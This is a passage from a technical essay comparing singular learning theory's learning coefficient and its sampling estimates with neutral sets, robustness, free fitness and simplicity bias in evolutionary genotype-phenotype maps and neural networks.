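up to a constant factor that the theorem does not supply. With 10,000 data points, a difference of 1/4 in λ gives odds of 10 to 1, the ratio between the widths for w⁴ and w². A difference of 2 gives odds of 100 million to 1. The odds keep growing as data accumulate, although neither region fits better than the other. If A has a multiplicity one higher than B, it gains a further factor of log n, which is about 9 here.

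Now suppose that B fits better, with a loss lower by ΔL, but is less degenerate, with a coefficient higher by Δλ. B has more posterior weight once

n ΔL > Δλ log n.

With ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 10, nΔL is 10 and Δλ log n is 69 at 1,000 data points, so the more degenerate region has most of the posterior weight. The two terms are equal at about 9,000 data points. At 100,000 they are 1,000 and 115, and almost all the weight is on the region that fits better. Any fixed advantage in loss eventually outweighs any fixed advantage in degeneracy, because the first term grows in proportion to n and the second only with its logarithm.

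The simple odds hold only if the two losses are equal on the actual training data, which is stricter than having equal expected loss. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, study a case where the training losses differ. They fit a single S-shaped curve to a symmetrical, flat-topped function. A rising curve and its falling mirror image fit equally well on average and have the same λ, but they make different predictions, so any given sample will fit one better by chance. The difference in total loss is typically of order √n, which outgrows λ log n. Which solution has more weight then depends more on chance variation in the sample than on degeneracy.

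Despite this restriction, the formula still applies to the choice between two networks that make the same predictions on every input from the training distribution but behave differently on other kinds of input. The two networks have the same loss on any sample, so no √n term arises between them.

A complex function can also have a low λ. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model, w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model computes f₂ at w = 0, where λ = 1/16, and f₁ at w = 1, where λ = 1/2. The lookup table therefore gets more posterior weight when both functions fit the data equally well. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, but it shows that λ depends on how the parameters encode functions.

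### What the theorem assumes

The argument assumes that the loss is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. This assumption guarantees the change of coordinates, and therefore the power law. The function exp(−1/w²), with value zero at w = 0, is smooth but not analytic. Its low-loss width shrinks like 1/√(log 1/ε), more slowly than any positive power of ε, so no positive λ describes it. ReLU networks don't meet the assumption because ReLU has a corner at zero. However, Lau and colleagues note that the usual conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and Kurumadani cites a learning coefficient that Miki Aoyagi derived for ReLU networks.

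The prior must be positive at the solutions, and the parameter space must be bounded. For the loss w², a prior density proportional to |w| would make the prior volume shrink like ε instead of √ε, so λ would be 1 instead of 1/2. A positive, smooth prior changes only the constant factor in the volume.

A further condition limits sampling noise. For a setting w, the total log-likelihood ratio over n independent data points has an average of nK(w), and the theorem requires its variance to be at most a constant multiple of nK(w). Both are then of order 1 where K(w) is about 1/n, and as K(w) increases, the average grows faster than the noise. The condition holds if some setting reproduces the truth exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. The example with two mirror-image curves violates it.

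The formula describes a fixed model as n goes to infinity. With finite data the leading constants can matter, since log n is only about 14 at a million data points. The formula also assumes exact Bayesian updating, and gradient descent may not follow the posterior.

### Estimating λ by sampling

Exact values of λ are rare, so researchers estimate it from how much the loss rises when they disturb a trained network. They weight each parameter setting by exp(−tK), where K is the rise in loss and t is a number they choose. If the volume near w* is proportional to ε^λ, the average of K is λ/t, so multiplying this average by t gives λ. For K = w², the average is 1/(2t), which gives the correct value of 1/2.

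The posterior itself corresponds to t = n, but the total rise in loss is then only about λ, which is in general no larger than the random error from the sample. Watanabe instead uses t = n/log n. The total rise is then about λ log n, while the random error grows only as √(log n), according to the expansion in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019).

Lau and colleagues adapted this to large networks. They start at the trained solution w* and take many small SGD steps, adding to each a pull back towards w* and some random noise. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The estimate is

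λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss along the walk − loss at w*).

The pull towards w* keeps the walk local, but it also changes the distribution being sampled. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimate still approaches the true λ if the pull has a suitable strength, and leave the proof to later work.

Estimates of the learning coefficient can be tested on deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by a series of matrices, because Aoyagi has derived the exact values for them. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, found that the estimates matched these values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. On a small ReLU network, SGLD also agreed with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step. That comparison tests the use of small batches but not the accuracy of the estimate, since the ReLU network's true λ is unknown.

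### How reliable the estimates are

The match in linear networks was a weaker test than it seemed. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the known value was the lowest λ among all perfect solutions, which is only a lower bound on the λ of a randomly chosen one. They constructed solutions whose own λ they could calculate and tested five samplers on them. Each sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where the average error was close to zero.

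Errors also depended on degeneracy. SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, which would exaggerate the difference between them. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step size for each parameter, did better overall, although its estimates were too high at typical solutions. Its failures were also easier to notice when the step size was too large, whereas plain SGLD could give a plausible but wrong estimate. No existing proof guarantees that these samplers converge on such losses. The standard proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and deep linear networks exceed it.

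In nonlinear networks, researchers have to choose the sampler's settings without a known answer to check against. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes looking for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays the same. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) rejects settings if the loss along the walk has large spikes or never levels off, or if independent walks level off at different values. These checks can catch an unstable walk, but a stable walk can still give a biased estimate. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the estimate for the same trained model changed steadily with the strength of the pull towards w*, and concludes that estimates must use identical settings to be compared.

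Even then, the estimates are a poor basis for calculating posterior odds. An error of 1 in the difference between two coefficients changes the calculated odds by a factor of n, the number of data points, so with 10,000 data points the odds are off by a factor of 10,000. The estimates are more useful for ranking solutions or following one network through training.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows how such comparisons can also go wrong. Cai tested several estimators on u² and u²v², which both have λ = 1/2, using t = 10,000 and adding noise to every loss measurement. An estimator that knew the true minimum loss gave 0.53 and 0.40. One that used the lowest noisy measurement as its baseline gave about 11 for both, because any error in the baseline is multiplied by t, so an error of 0.001 adds 10 to the estimate.

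Even with perfect sampling, the estimate for u²v² would be too low, at 0.43 for t = 10,000, because u²v² has a multiplicity of 2, which makes the estimate approach 1/2 extremely slowly. By Cai's formula, t would have to be about 10^41 for the estimate to reach 0.49 with the same strength of pull.

Cai then followed five small networks as they learned to recognise handwritten digits. Between epochs 40 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the average estimate of λ rose from 253 to 373 when the baseline was the loss at the current checkpoint, but fell from 503 to 91 when the baseline was the loss at the final checkpoint. After the first epoch, the estimate based on the current checkpoint was about −3,161, although λ can never be negative. The local learning coefficient is defined at a minimum, and a network that is still training may not be at one. Cai's own method needs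 no baseline. It measures how much the loss varies along the walk and subtracts the part due to batch noise. The results still depend on how far the walk can move, so Cai treats them as measurements at a chosen scale, not estimates of λ.

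## How closely does a learning coefficient correspond to the size of a neutral set?

Neutral set size and the learning coefficient both describe how much of its space a solution occupies, but the first is a count of genotypes and the second is an exponent. They are easiest to compare in a model where both are simple to calculate. Biologists already use such a model to explain why robustness grows with the logarithm of phenotype frequency.

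### Constrained and free sites

Suppose a phenotype requires one particular letter at each of k sites in a sequence of length L, while the other L − k sites can have any letter. With an alphabet of K letters, the neutral set contains K^(L−k) genotypes, so the phenotype frequency is

F_p = K^(−k).

Every mutation at a free site is neutral, and every mutation at a constrained site changes the phenotype. The robustness is therefore

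ρ_p = 1 − k/L = 1 + (log_K F_p)/L,

which is a straight line on a plot of robustness against the logarithm of frequency.

Greenbury and Ahnert (2015), in *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, argue that this division explains many properties that genotype-phenotype maps share. In RNA, for example, mutations in the paired stretches change the fold much more often than mutations in the loops. They tested the idea on an artificial map of 16-digit binary sequences. A sequence is "coding" up to and including the first 11, and the digits after that have no effect. Each distinct coding part is a separate phenotype. The phenotype 0011 leaves 12 digits free, so it has 4,096 genotypes, a frequency of 1/16 and a robustness of 0.75. The phenotype 000011 has 1,024 genotypes and a robustness of 0.625.

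This map reproduces the strong bias of RNA, with a few very large neutral sets and many small ones, because there are more ways to write a long coding part than a short one. It also reproduces the logarithmic relation between robustness and frequency. A map that assigned phenotypes to sequences at random would not, because a genotype's neighbours would share its phenotype only about as often as other genotypes do. A phenotype with a frequency of 1/65,536 would have a robustness of about 0.000015 in the random map, compared with 0.6 if it had the same frequency because it fixed 8 of 20 sites, with four possible letters at each.

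The pattern also occurs outside molecules. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, enumerated all 46 million biomorphs within a fixed range of gene values and found that robustness again grew with the logarithm of frequency. The free sites arise because the ninth gene sets the number of rounds of branching in the drawing, and when that number is low, some of the other genes never affect the picture.

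### The same model with continuous parameters

The comparison that follows is an original calculation, not a result from either literature. Take a model with d parameters whose loss near a solution is

w₁² + w₂² + … + w_k²,

so that k directions matter and the other d − k are completely free. Each direction that matters adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, which gives λ = k/2 and a posterior weight of order n^(−k/2) with n data points. This is the biological formula K^(−k) with √n in place of K. The posterior confines each constrained parameter to an interval about 1/√n wide, so the data can distinguish roughly √n values of it, as if the parameter were a letter from an alphabet of that size.

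The table compares a solution that fixes 8 sites or directions with one that fixes 12, using L = d = 20 and K = 4.

| | Fixes 8 | Fixes 12 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotypes in the neutral set | 16,777,216 | 65,536 | 256 |
| Robustness | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Learning coefficient λ | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Posterior weight (leading order) | n^(−4) | n^(−6) | n² |

The posterior ratio, n², equals the ratio of neutral set sizes, 256, when n = 16 data points. With 10,000 data points, the posterior ratio is 100 million, while the ratio of neutral set sizes is still 256.

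In this model, λ corresponds to the logarithm of neutral set size, not to the size itself. The number of constrained sites is k = −log_K F_p, and λ is half the number of constrained directions. We can also calculate k from robustness, since k = L(1 − ρ_p). Simple examples can therefore support both writers who equate degeneracy with robustness and those who equate it with neutral set size.

The match extends to partial constraints. A site that accepts two of the four letters multiplies the frequency by 1/2, or 4^(−1/2), so it counts as half a constrained site. A direction in which the loss is w⁴ instead of w² has λ = 1/4 and multiplies the weight by n^(−1/4), so its exponent is half that of a w² direction. Robustness does not follow the same rule. Only one of the three possible mutations at the half-constrained site is neutral, so the site's robustness is 1/3, whereas the linear relation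 predicts 1/2. That relation is exact only when every site is either fully constrained or fully free.

### What the exponent leaves out

The size of a neutral set is the number of genotypes in it, whereas the learning coefficient λ describes only how fast the volume of parameters with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε decreases. That volume also depends on the constant c in the volume law c ε^λ, which can be as important as the exponent.

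Suppose two regions have low-loss volumes of 1000 ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/4) at small ε. The second region is more degenerate because its exponent is smaller, but at ε = 10^(−8) its volume is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the first. The second region is larger only when ε is below 10^(−12). With n data points, the posterior's tolerance is about 1/n, so this threshold corresponds to about a trillion data points.

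Curvature is one source of this constant. In the 20-parameter example, suppose the solution with 8 constrained directions has 100 times the curvature in each of them. Its learning coefficient is still 4, but its weight falls by a factor of 10^8. With a uniform prior between −1 and 1, the solution with 12 constrained directions then has more posterior weight until there are about 7,900 data points. At 1,000 data points it has about 60 times as much, although its learning coefficient is higher by 2.

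Separate copies of a region also change only the constant. One thousand separate regions, each with a volume of ε^(1/2), have a combined volume of 1000 ε^(1/2), with the same exponent as one region. The size of a neutral set, however, is the sum over all its pieces. If a function has several low-loss regions with different coefficients, its total weight is a sum of terms c_i n^(−λ_i), and the term with the lowest λ dominates once n is large enough. At smaller n, many less degenerate regions can together outweigh it.

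The local learning coefficient, λ, describes the surroundings of one solution, so in this respect it resembles robustness more than neutral set size. Srivastava and colleagues distinguish genotypic robustness, which is that of a single genotype, from phenotypic robustness, which is the average over the whole neutral set. An estimate of λ at one trained network is closer to genotypic robustness. It does not measure how many similar regions exist elsewhere, just as the robustness of one RNA sequence does not give the number of sequences with the same fold.

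### Why continuous parameters need a tolerance

In the 20-parameter model with k = 8, the exact solutions are the points where w₁ to w₈ are all zero. They form a flat 12-dimensional sheet in a 20-dimensional space, so their volume is zero. With k = 12, the sheet has 8 dimensions and its volume is also zero. Comparing the volumes of exact solutions therefore cannot show which sheet is larger, even though the corresponding neutral sets differ in size by a factor of 256.

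Some functions have an exact neutral set with positive volume. If a ReLU neuron's bias is so negative that no allowed input can activate it, small changes to its weights don't change the function. A network whose only hidden neuron is in this state computes the same constant throughout a region of parameter space with positive volume, so λ is zero there. For most functions, however, the exact neutral set has zero volume, and the comparison needs a tolerance ε to give it positive volume.

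In Bayesian learning the tolerance is about 1/n, so the volume that counts changes with n. Neutral set size, such as the number of RNA sequences that share a fold, doesn't depend on the number of generations or the size of the population. The learning coefficient doesn't depend on n either, but its effect on the odds changes with n.

### Biological models with continuous parameters

Some biological models have continuous parameters rather than discrete sequences. A model of a biochemical network, for example, describes how the amounts of molecules change over time, and its parameters are quantities such as reaction rates. Daniels, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology*, compared the regions of parameter space where such models have low loss with neutral sets.

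A model is sloppy if its behaviour is very sensitive to a few combinations of parameters, called stiff directions, and almost insensitive to many others. The eigenvalues of the Hessian measure this sensitivity, and each stiff direction has a large eigenvalue. In sloppy models the eigenvalues are spread roughly evenly over many powers of ten. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) reported this pattern in models from across systems biology, sixteen in all according to Daniels and colleagues.

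Robustness in this setting is the share of parameter changes of size δ that alter the model's behaviour by less than some tolerance r. If h_j are the eigenvalues, the formula of Daniels and colleagues is approximately

R = Π √(h_crit / h_j), with h_crit = r²/δ²,

where the product includes only directions with h_j above h_crit. In the other directions, even the largest allowed change has too little effect to matter. With h_crit = 1 and stiff eigenvalues of 100 and 10,000, for example, the robustness is 1/10 × 1/100, or one in a thousand, regardless of how many sloppy directions there are.

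This formula contains the exponent from the earlier calculation. Halving r halves the contribution of every stiff direction, so with k stiff directions R is proportional to r^k. Since the loss grows with the square of the change in behaviour, R is proportional to the loss tolerance raised to the power k/2. But here k depends on the tolerance, because h_crit falls as r falls and directions that were sloppy become stiff.

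A sloppy model can therefore act like a degenerate one without being degenerate in Watanabe's sense. Suppose a model has 20 parameters, with eigenvalues 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on down to 10^(−19). None is zero, so the model is regular and λ = 10. But at a tolerance of 10^(−4), only four or five directions are stiff, and the formula gives a low-loss volume of about 10^(−5) of the total. A model with six directions of eigenvalue 1 and 14 completely free ones has λ = 3, but its volume at the same tolerance is only 10^(−12). The model with the higher learning coefficient has ten million times the volume, and its volume remains larger until the tolerance falls to about 10^(−11).

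The same effect would lower an estimate of λ. With 10,000 data points, the standard sampling method would estimate λ for this sloppy model at about 1.8 instead of 10, because most directions are too flat to affect the loss at that scale. The lower value may be more useful for predicting posterior weight at 10,000 data points, but it is not the λ in the theorem.

Daniels and colleagues' main biological example is the segment polarity network, a set of genes that produces a repeating pattern in the fruit fly embryo. An earlier model of this network has 48 parameters, and about one in 200 randomly chosen parameter sets gave the correct pattern. If all 48 parameters mattered equally and independently, each would need about a 90% chance of having an acceptable value. (The paper gives 94%, but 0.94^48 is about one in 20.) If only five combinations of parameters matter, each needs only a 35% chance,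 which makes the success rate much less surprising.

Daniels and colleagues conclude that the robustness does not need an evolutionary explanation, because chemical networks naturally depend on only a few combinations of their parameters. Their eigenvalue analysis supports this for most directions, even though it measures changes in the full time course of every component, a stricter standard than producing the right pattern. Most directions were too sloppy to limit the parameters within the range that the original modellers had explored, typically a factor of a thousand for each parameter. That range serves the same purpose as a bounded prior, since without a limit the sloppy directions would have no definite volume.

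Another of their examples shows how new requirements reduce the number of free directions. Some bacteria keep time with a protein called KaiC, whose chemical changes proceed at the same overall pace between 25 and 35 °C, although the individual reactions should run about twice as fast at 35 °C. In a model with 36 parameters, fitting the data at all temperatures together produced roughly one more stiff direction than fitting the data at a single temperature. Most of the space remained free, so the parameter regions that worked at each temperature could still overlap.

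### Free fitness and the steady state of evolution

So far the comparison has covered only volume, but the posterior also depends on how well each solution fits. In evolution, the long-run balance between mutation, selection and drift combines the two in the same way when mutations are rare.

Suppose that nearly all individuals share one genotype at any time, and that p and q are two equally fit phenotypes. The population moves from q to p at a rate proportional to the local frequency φ_pq, and back at a rate proportional to φ_qp. In a steady state, moves in both directions are equally common, so the ratio of time spent at p to time spent at q is φ_pq / φ_qp. Since N_q φ_pq = N_p φ_qp, this ratio equals N_p / N_q. The number of mutational links between the phenotypes cancels out, so having fewer links makes switches rarer but doesn't change the long-run ratio.

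Selection changes the chance that a mutant takes over. If the logarithm of p's fitness is higher than that of q's by s, the standard formula for the Wright-Fisher model makes a p mutant more likely to take over a q population than the reverse by a factor of exp(2(N − 1)s). The long-run share of each phenotype is therefore

weight of p ∝ N_p × f_p^ν,

where f_p is its fitness and ν = 2(N − 1). Haldane, Manhart and Morozov (2013), in *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites*, give the general version for single genotypes, in which the number of genotypes becomes the distribution that mutation alone would produce. The exponent depends on the population model. In the Moran model, where one individual at a time is replaced, it is N_e − 1, with N_e the effective population size.

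Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, used this steady state to draw an exact analogy with thermodynamics. Their analysis also shows that at steady state, changes that raise fitness are as frequent as changes that lower it, contrary to a basic tenet of the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution. They describe the balance between selection and drift with a quantity called free fitness, which Schaper and Louis trace to a 1988 paper by Iwasa. Khatri and Goldstein (2015), in *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution*, write it for phenotypes as

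free fitness = log f_p + (log N_p)/ν.

Multiplying by ν gives the logarithm of the weight above. The corresponding expression for a region of parameter space is V(1/n) × exp(−nL), where V is the prior volume of nearly optimal settings and L is the training loss. The terms match as follows.

| Steady state of evolution | Bayesian posterior |
|---|---|
| Log fitness | Minus the training loss per example |
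| Exponent ν, set by population size | Number of data points n |
| Number of genotypes N_p | Prior volume V(1/n) |
| Bias in which mutations occur | Non-uniform prior |
| Free fitness times ν | Minus the free energy |

Population size thus plays the same role as the amount of data in learning. Small populations favour phenotypes with many genotypes, just as small datasets favour degenerate solutions over solutions that fit slightly better. In a population of 1,000, a phenotype with a neutral set 256 times smaller than its rival's needs a fitness advantage of only about 0.28% to have equal weight in the long run. In a population of 100, it needs about 2.8%.

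Usage varies between papers. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* (2010) calls the contribution of mutation a "mutational entropy". *Mount Fuji’s stubby peak* (2026) uses "free fitness" for the logarithm of the total weight of all genotypes. This version is the closest counterpart of Bayesian free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the same kind of total.

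### How a learning coefficient can appear in evolution

One row of the table matches only partly, because N_p is a fixed number while V(1/n) shrinks as n grows. V(1/n) shrinks because a low-loss region contains settings with slightly different losses, and a larger n magnifies those differences. There are no such differences to magnify in a neutral set, since all its genotypes have the same phenotype and therefore the same fitness, at least in these models.

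If fitness also varies gradually, the mismatch largely disappears. Suppose log fitness falls off as x² around an optimum, where x is a continuous trait with genotypes spread evenly along it. The long-run weight of the region is then the integral of exp(−νx²), which is proportional to ν^(−1/2). This is the same integral that gives λ = 1/2 for the loss w², with population size in place of the amount of data. Real sequences are discrete, so the weight stops shrinking once ν is so large that only the fittest sequences contribute, and it then depends again on a fixed number of genotypes.

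Khatri and Goldstein study a case of this kind, in which a protein binds to a stretch of DNA and fitness falls with the number of mismatches between them. Far more pairs of sequences mismatch at about half their positions than match everywhere. In Khatri and Goldstein's approximation, the most probable number of mismatches is 1/(2κN_e + 2/ℓ), where κ is the strength of selection, N_e the effective population size and ℓ the number of positions. With 20 positions and κ = 0.001, this is 5 mismatches in a population of 50 and 0.5 in a population of 950. The smaller population is therefore usually closer to the point where binding fails. They use this to explain why small populations that separate might become incompatible sooner, since a hybrid combines the protein of one population with the DNA of the other.

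### When the steady-state formula applies

The formula requires mutations to be rare enough that each one spreads or disappears before the next arises. Haldane and colleagues require the mutation rate per letter to be far below 1/(L N_e log N_e), which is 1.4 × 10^(−5) for a population of 1,000 and a site of 10 letters. In their simulations, the distribution departed from the formula at higher rates and eventually approached the one mutation alone would produce. When mutation supply is high, robustness also matters separately from N_p, because the population concentrates on well-connected genotypes.

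The population must also have had time to reach the steady state. Haldane and colleagues expected this to take about 1/u generations, where u is the mutation rate per letter, and simulations at u = 10^(−6) took about 4 million generations. For yeast, they estimated 5 billion generations, or about 2 million years, which is shorter than the 5 to 10 million years since its most recent split from another species. They considered the formula reasonable for yeast, so they used it in reverse to infer how binding strength affects fitness for 12 proteins from the DNA sites found in the genome.

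Those sites are short, and fitness changes gradually with binding strength, so selection can improve them one letter at a time. Rare RNA folds are much harder to find. In Schaper and Louis's simulations of 20-letter RNAs, 1/u was 100,000 generations, far below the 10^13 or more needed to find every accessible fold.

For one artificial kind of evolution, the match with Bayesian statistics is exact. *Evolution with recombination as a Metropolis-Hastings sampling procedure* (Poulton, Altenberg and Watkins, 2022) models a population of genomes with two possible letters at each site. Genomes die at a rate inversely proportional to their fitness. When one dies, a new genome immediately replaces it, taking the letter at each site from a randomly chosen survivor, apart from occasional mutations. The long-run probability of a population is the product of a breeding factor, which acts as the prior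 and does not depend on fitness, and a selection factor, which acts as the likelihood and depends only on fitness.

This goes further than the identity between Bayesian updating and the replicator equation, because it includes mutation and finite population size. But the posterior is a distribution over whole populations, not single genotypes, and the breeding factor is not neutral set size. At low mutation rates, this factor favours populations whose members are alike, since new genomes copy existing ones. Poulton and colleagues also assume that each newborn has the entire population as its parents, to keep the mathematics solvable.

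### Steady state and first arrival

Free fitness and the arrival of the frequent both favour phenotypes with large neutral sets, but Schaper and Louis stress that they are different effects. Free fitness assumes that the population is at or near a steady state and has had the chance to visit all the competing phenotypes many times. The arrival of the frequent occurs when a fitter phenotype has rarely or never appeared. In their competition between two 12-letter folds, they note that free fitness could describe the results at high mutation rates, where the rare fold appeared fairly regularly, but not a search in which the environment changes before the population finds the fitter phenotype.

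In the earlier rough calculation for that contest, the rare fold took over first only about 18% of the time, despite an advantage of 2% against 0.2%. If its neutral set is 45 times smaller than that of the frequent fold, the steady-state formula for the same population of 1,000 (ν = 1,998) gives long-run odds of about 60 trillion to one in favour of the rare fold. Given enough time, the population would drift back from the frequent fold to the starting one, find the rare fold, and almost never leave it.

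The Bayesian posterior corresponds to the steady-state calculation, since neither depends on where a search starts or how long it runs. A large neutral set increases both a phenotype's long-run share and how quickly mutation finds it, so the two effects are easy to confuse. They differ most when a better solution exists but is hard to find. With enough data, the posterior gives that solution more weight, but a search of limited length may end before reaching it.

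## Which phenotypes and which learned functions occupy the most space?

In most of the maps researchers have tested, the outputs produced by the most inputs are simple, such as symmetrical shapes and functions that follow a short rule. This tendency is called simplicity bias. Algorithmic information theory, which studies how short an object's description can be, explains part of it.

### Why common outputs must be simple

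Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain the idea with monkeys at typewriters. On a keyboard with M keys, a monkey types any particular string of 1,000 digits with probability 1/M^1000. If a computer instead runs what the monkey types as a program, a 21-character instruction can make it print "01" 500 times, and the monkey types that instruction with probability 1/M^21. A string without any pattern does not become more likely in this way, because a program that prints it has to contain the whole string.

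The Kolmogorov complexity C(x) of an output x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. According to the coding theorem, a random program on a universal computer, which can run any program, outputs x with probability 2^(−C(x)), up to a constant factor. The theorem does not apply directly to a process like RNA folding, which is not a universal computer, and no general method can calculate C(x) exactly. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker version for ordinary maps such as RNA folding.

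Suppose that a short program runs the map on every possible input and lists each output with its probability P(x). A standard coding method can then give each output a codeword of about −log₂ P(x) bits, so an output that takes up 1/1,024 of the inputs gets a codeword of about 10 bits. The program and the codeword together are enough to reproduce x. If the program is short, x cannot be much more complex than its codeword is long, so a common output must be simple. Written as an upper limit, this becomes

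P(x) ≤ 2^(−a·C(x) − b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on x. In practice, C(x) is an estimate from a data-compression method. For RNA sequences of 55 letters, Dingle and colleagues put a at 0.32, so every ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit about ninefold.

The derivation requires a nonlinear map with a short description, many outputs and far more inputs than outputs. Compression must also give a reasonable estimate of complexity. It overestimates the complexity of the digits of π, which look random even though a short program can print them.

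### Why simple outputs can still be rare

By this argument, an output produced by a large share of the inputs is simple, but it does not follow that a simple output is produced by a large share of the inputs. On a universal computer both are true, because the shortest program for an output is itself a possible input, which guarantees that output a minimum probability. RNA folding has no such guarantee, so a fold may be easy to describe even though very few sequences produce it.

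Dingle and colleagues therefore expect the limit to be close to the true probability for most inputs but far above it for many outputs. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* adds that outputs far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs have little total probability, even if there are many of them.

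A map with no bias also satisfies the limit. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) acknowledge in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that the argument shows what form any bias will take but does not prove that a map is biased. For the most complex outputs, the limit is close to the average probability of an output. Those outputs cannot be much more common than average, so a strong bias has to favour simpler outputs.

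This conclusion depends on the map having a short description. Dingle and colleagues built a map that multiplies a string of 32 binary digits by a fixed matrix of random +1s and −1s, then turns each entry of the result into 0 or 1 according to its sign. The map is strongly biased, with over half of the inputs producing fewer than 0.1% of the outputs. But the common outputs are no simpler than the rare ones. Describing the matrix takes 1,024 bits, far more than the 32 bits of any output, so the details of the matrix determine which outputs are common. Simplicity bias appeared when they used matrices that a short rule could generate.

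The matrix resembles a layer of a neural network, but it is a fixed part of the map, whereas a network's weights are inputs to the parameter-function map. Only the architecture and the list of data points are fixed parts of that map, and an architecture usually has a short description.

### Protein complexes, RNA and biomorphs

Many proteins work in complexes that assemble themselves from separate units. Johnston and colleagues analysed about 34,000 of these complexes from the Protein Data Bank and measured each one's complexity by the number of different binding surfaces it needs. Among complexes of six units, the common arrangements were highly symmetrical and needed few kinds of surface.

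One study simulated square tiles that stick together into larger shapes, to find out whether mutation alone could make symmetrical shapes common. The genome is a string of 384 binary digits that specifies up to 16 kinds of tile and which sides bind. There are 13,079,255 possible shapes made of 16 tiles, and the simulation gave all of them the same maximum fitness. Only 17 of these shapes belong to the two most symmetrical classes, but they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. How often a shape appeared in a random sample of 100 million genomes also predicted how often it evolved.

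This result arises because a symmetrical shape uses the same tile several times, so it needs fewer tile types and leaves more of the genome free to vary. Similarly, in Dawkins's biomorphs, the drawings in which some genes have no effect are also the simple ones.

Selection cannot explain the symmetry of the simulated shapes, since they were all equally fit. Johnston and colleagues argue that biased variation is also the main cause of symmetry in real protein complexes. Their evidence for this is less direct, because they sampled genomes for the tile model and not for proteins. The simulations do not rule out that symmetry also helps real complexes function.

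Johnston and colleagues also found that the match between natural and random RNA extends from broad shapes to the complete folds of 30-letter sequences, with a correlation of 0.71. In both sets, the common folds were simpler than the rare ones.

A further test used continuous parameters, the 156 biochemical parameters in a model of the yeast cell cycle. Johnston and colleagues calculated how the amount of one protein complex changed over time for 5 million random settings. Simple curves were exponentially more common than complex ones, and the curve for the model's natural parameter values was the simplest and most common. This does not show that the curve evolved because random variation often produces it, since a working cell cycle may need a simple rhythm.

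### Random sampling of neural networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for the same bias in neural networks. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, and one output converted to 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. Because the functions are finite in number, each can occupy a positive volume of parameter space. The probability P(f) of a function f is the share of random parameter settings that produce it, and is the direct counterpart of phenotype frequency.

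One study sampled up to 10 billion parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(88.7 r), so the most common one accounted for about 1% of the samples. If all functions were equally likely, almost none would appear twice. Every high-probability function was simple by a compression measure. Extended to all 2^128 functions, the formula gives probabilities that range over 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolated, since 10 billion samples can cover at most ten.

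This experiment showed that the bias exists in a small random network, but not that it causes trained networks to generalise. Valle Pérez and colleagues could not weaken the bias to see whether performance fell, because the choice of parameter distribution had little effect on the probabilities.

### What happens in the chaotic regime

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias towards simple functions in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They replaced ReLU with tanh in a network of 10 layers, each 40 neurons wide, and again used seven binary inputs. When the standard deviation σ_w of its random weights is large enough, such a network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Mingard and colleagues sampled 100 million parameter settings for values of σ_w from 1 to 8. The bias weakened as σ_w increased.

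Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at σ_w = 8, the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. But there are roughly 2^C functions of complexity C, so complex functions can be more probable as a group. At σ_w = 1, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−C), which cancels the growth in their number and makes all levels of complexity about equally likely.

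A slightly weaker bias changes this balance greatly. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−0.8C), any particular 20-bit function is about 2 × 10^19 times more likely than any particular 100-bit function. But 100-bit functions as a group are about 65,000 times more likely than 20-bit functions as a group, so a random parameter setting will nearly always give a complex function.

Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set perfectly. They repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. Networks with σ_w = 1 usually learned a function simpler than the target, while chaotic networks, with σ_w = 8, usually learned a more complex one. The chaotic networks generalised much worse when the target was simple. Both kinds did badly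 on very complex targets, where a preference for simple functions does not help.

Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Increasing σ_w or adding layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime, increased the error on new images.

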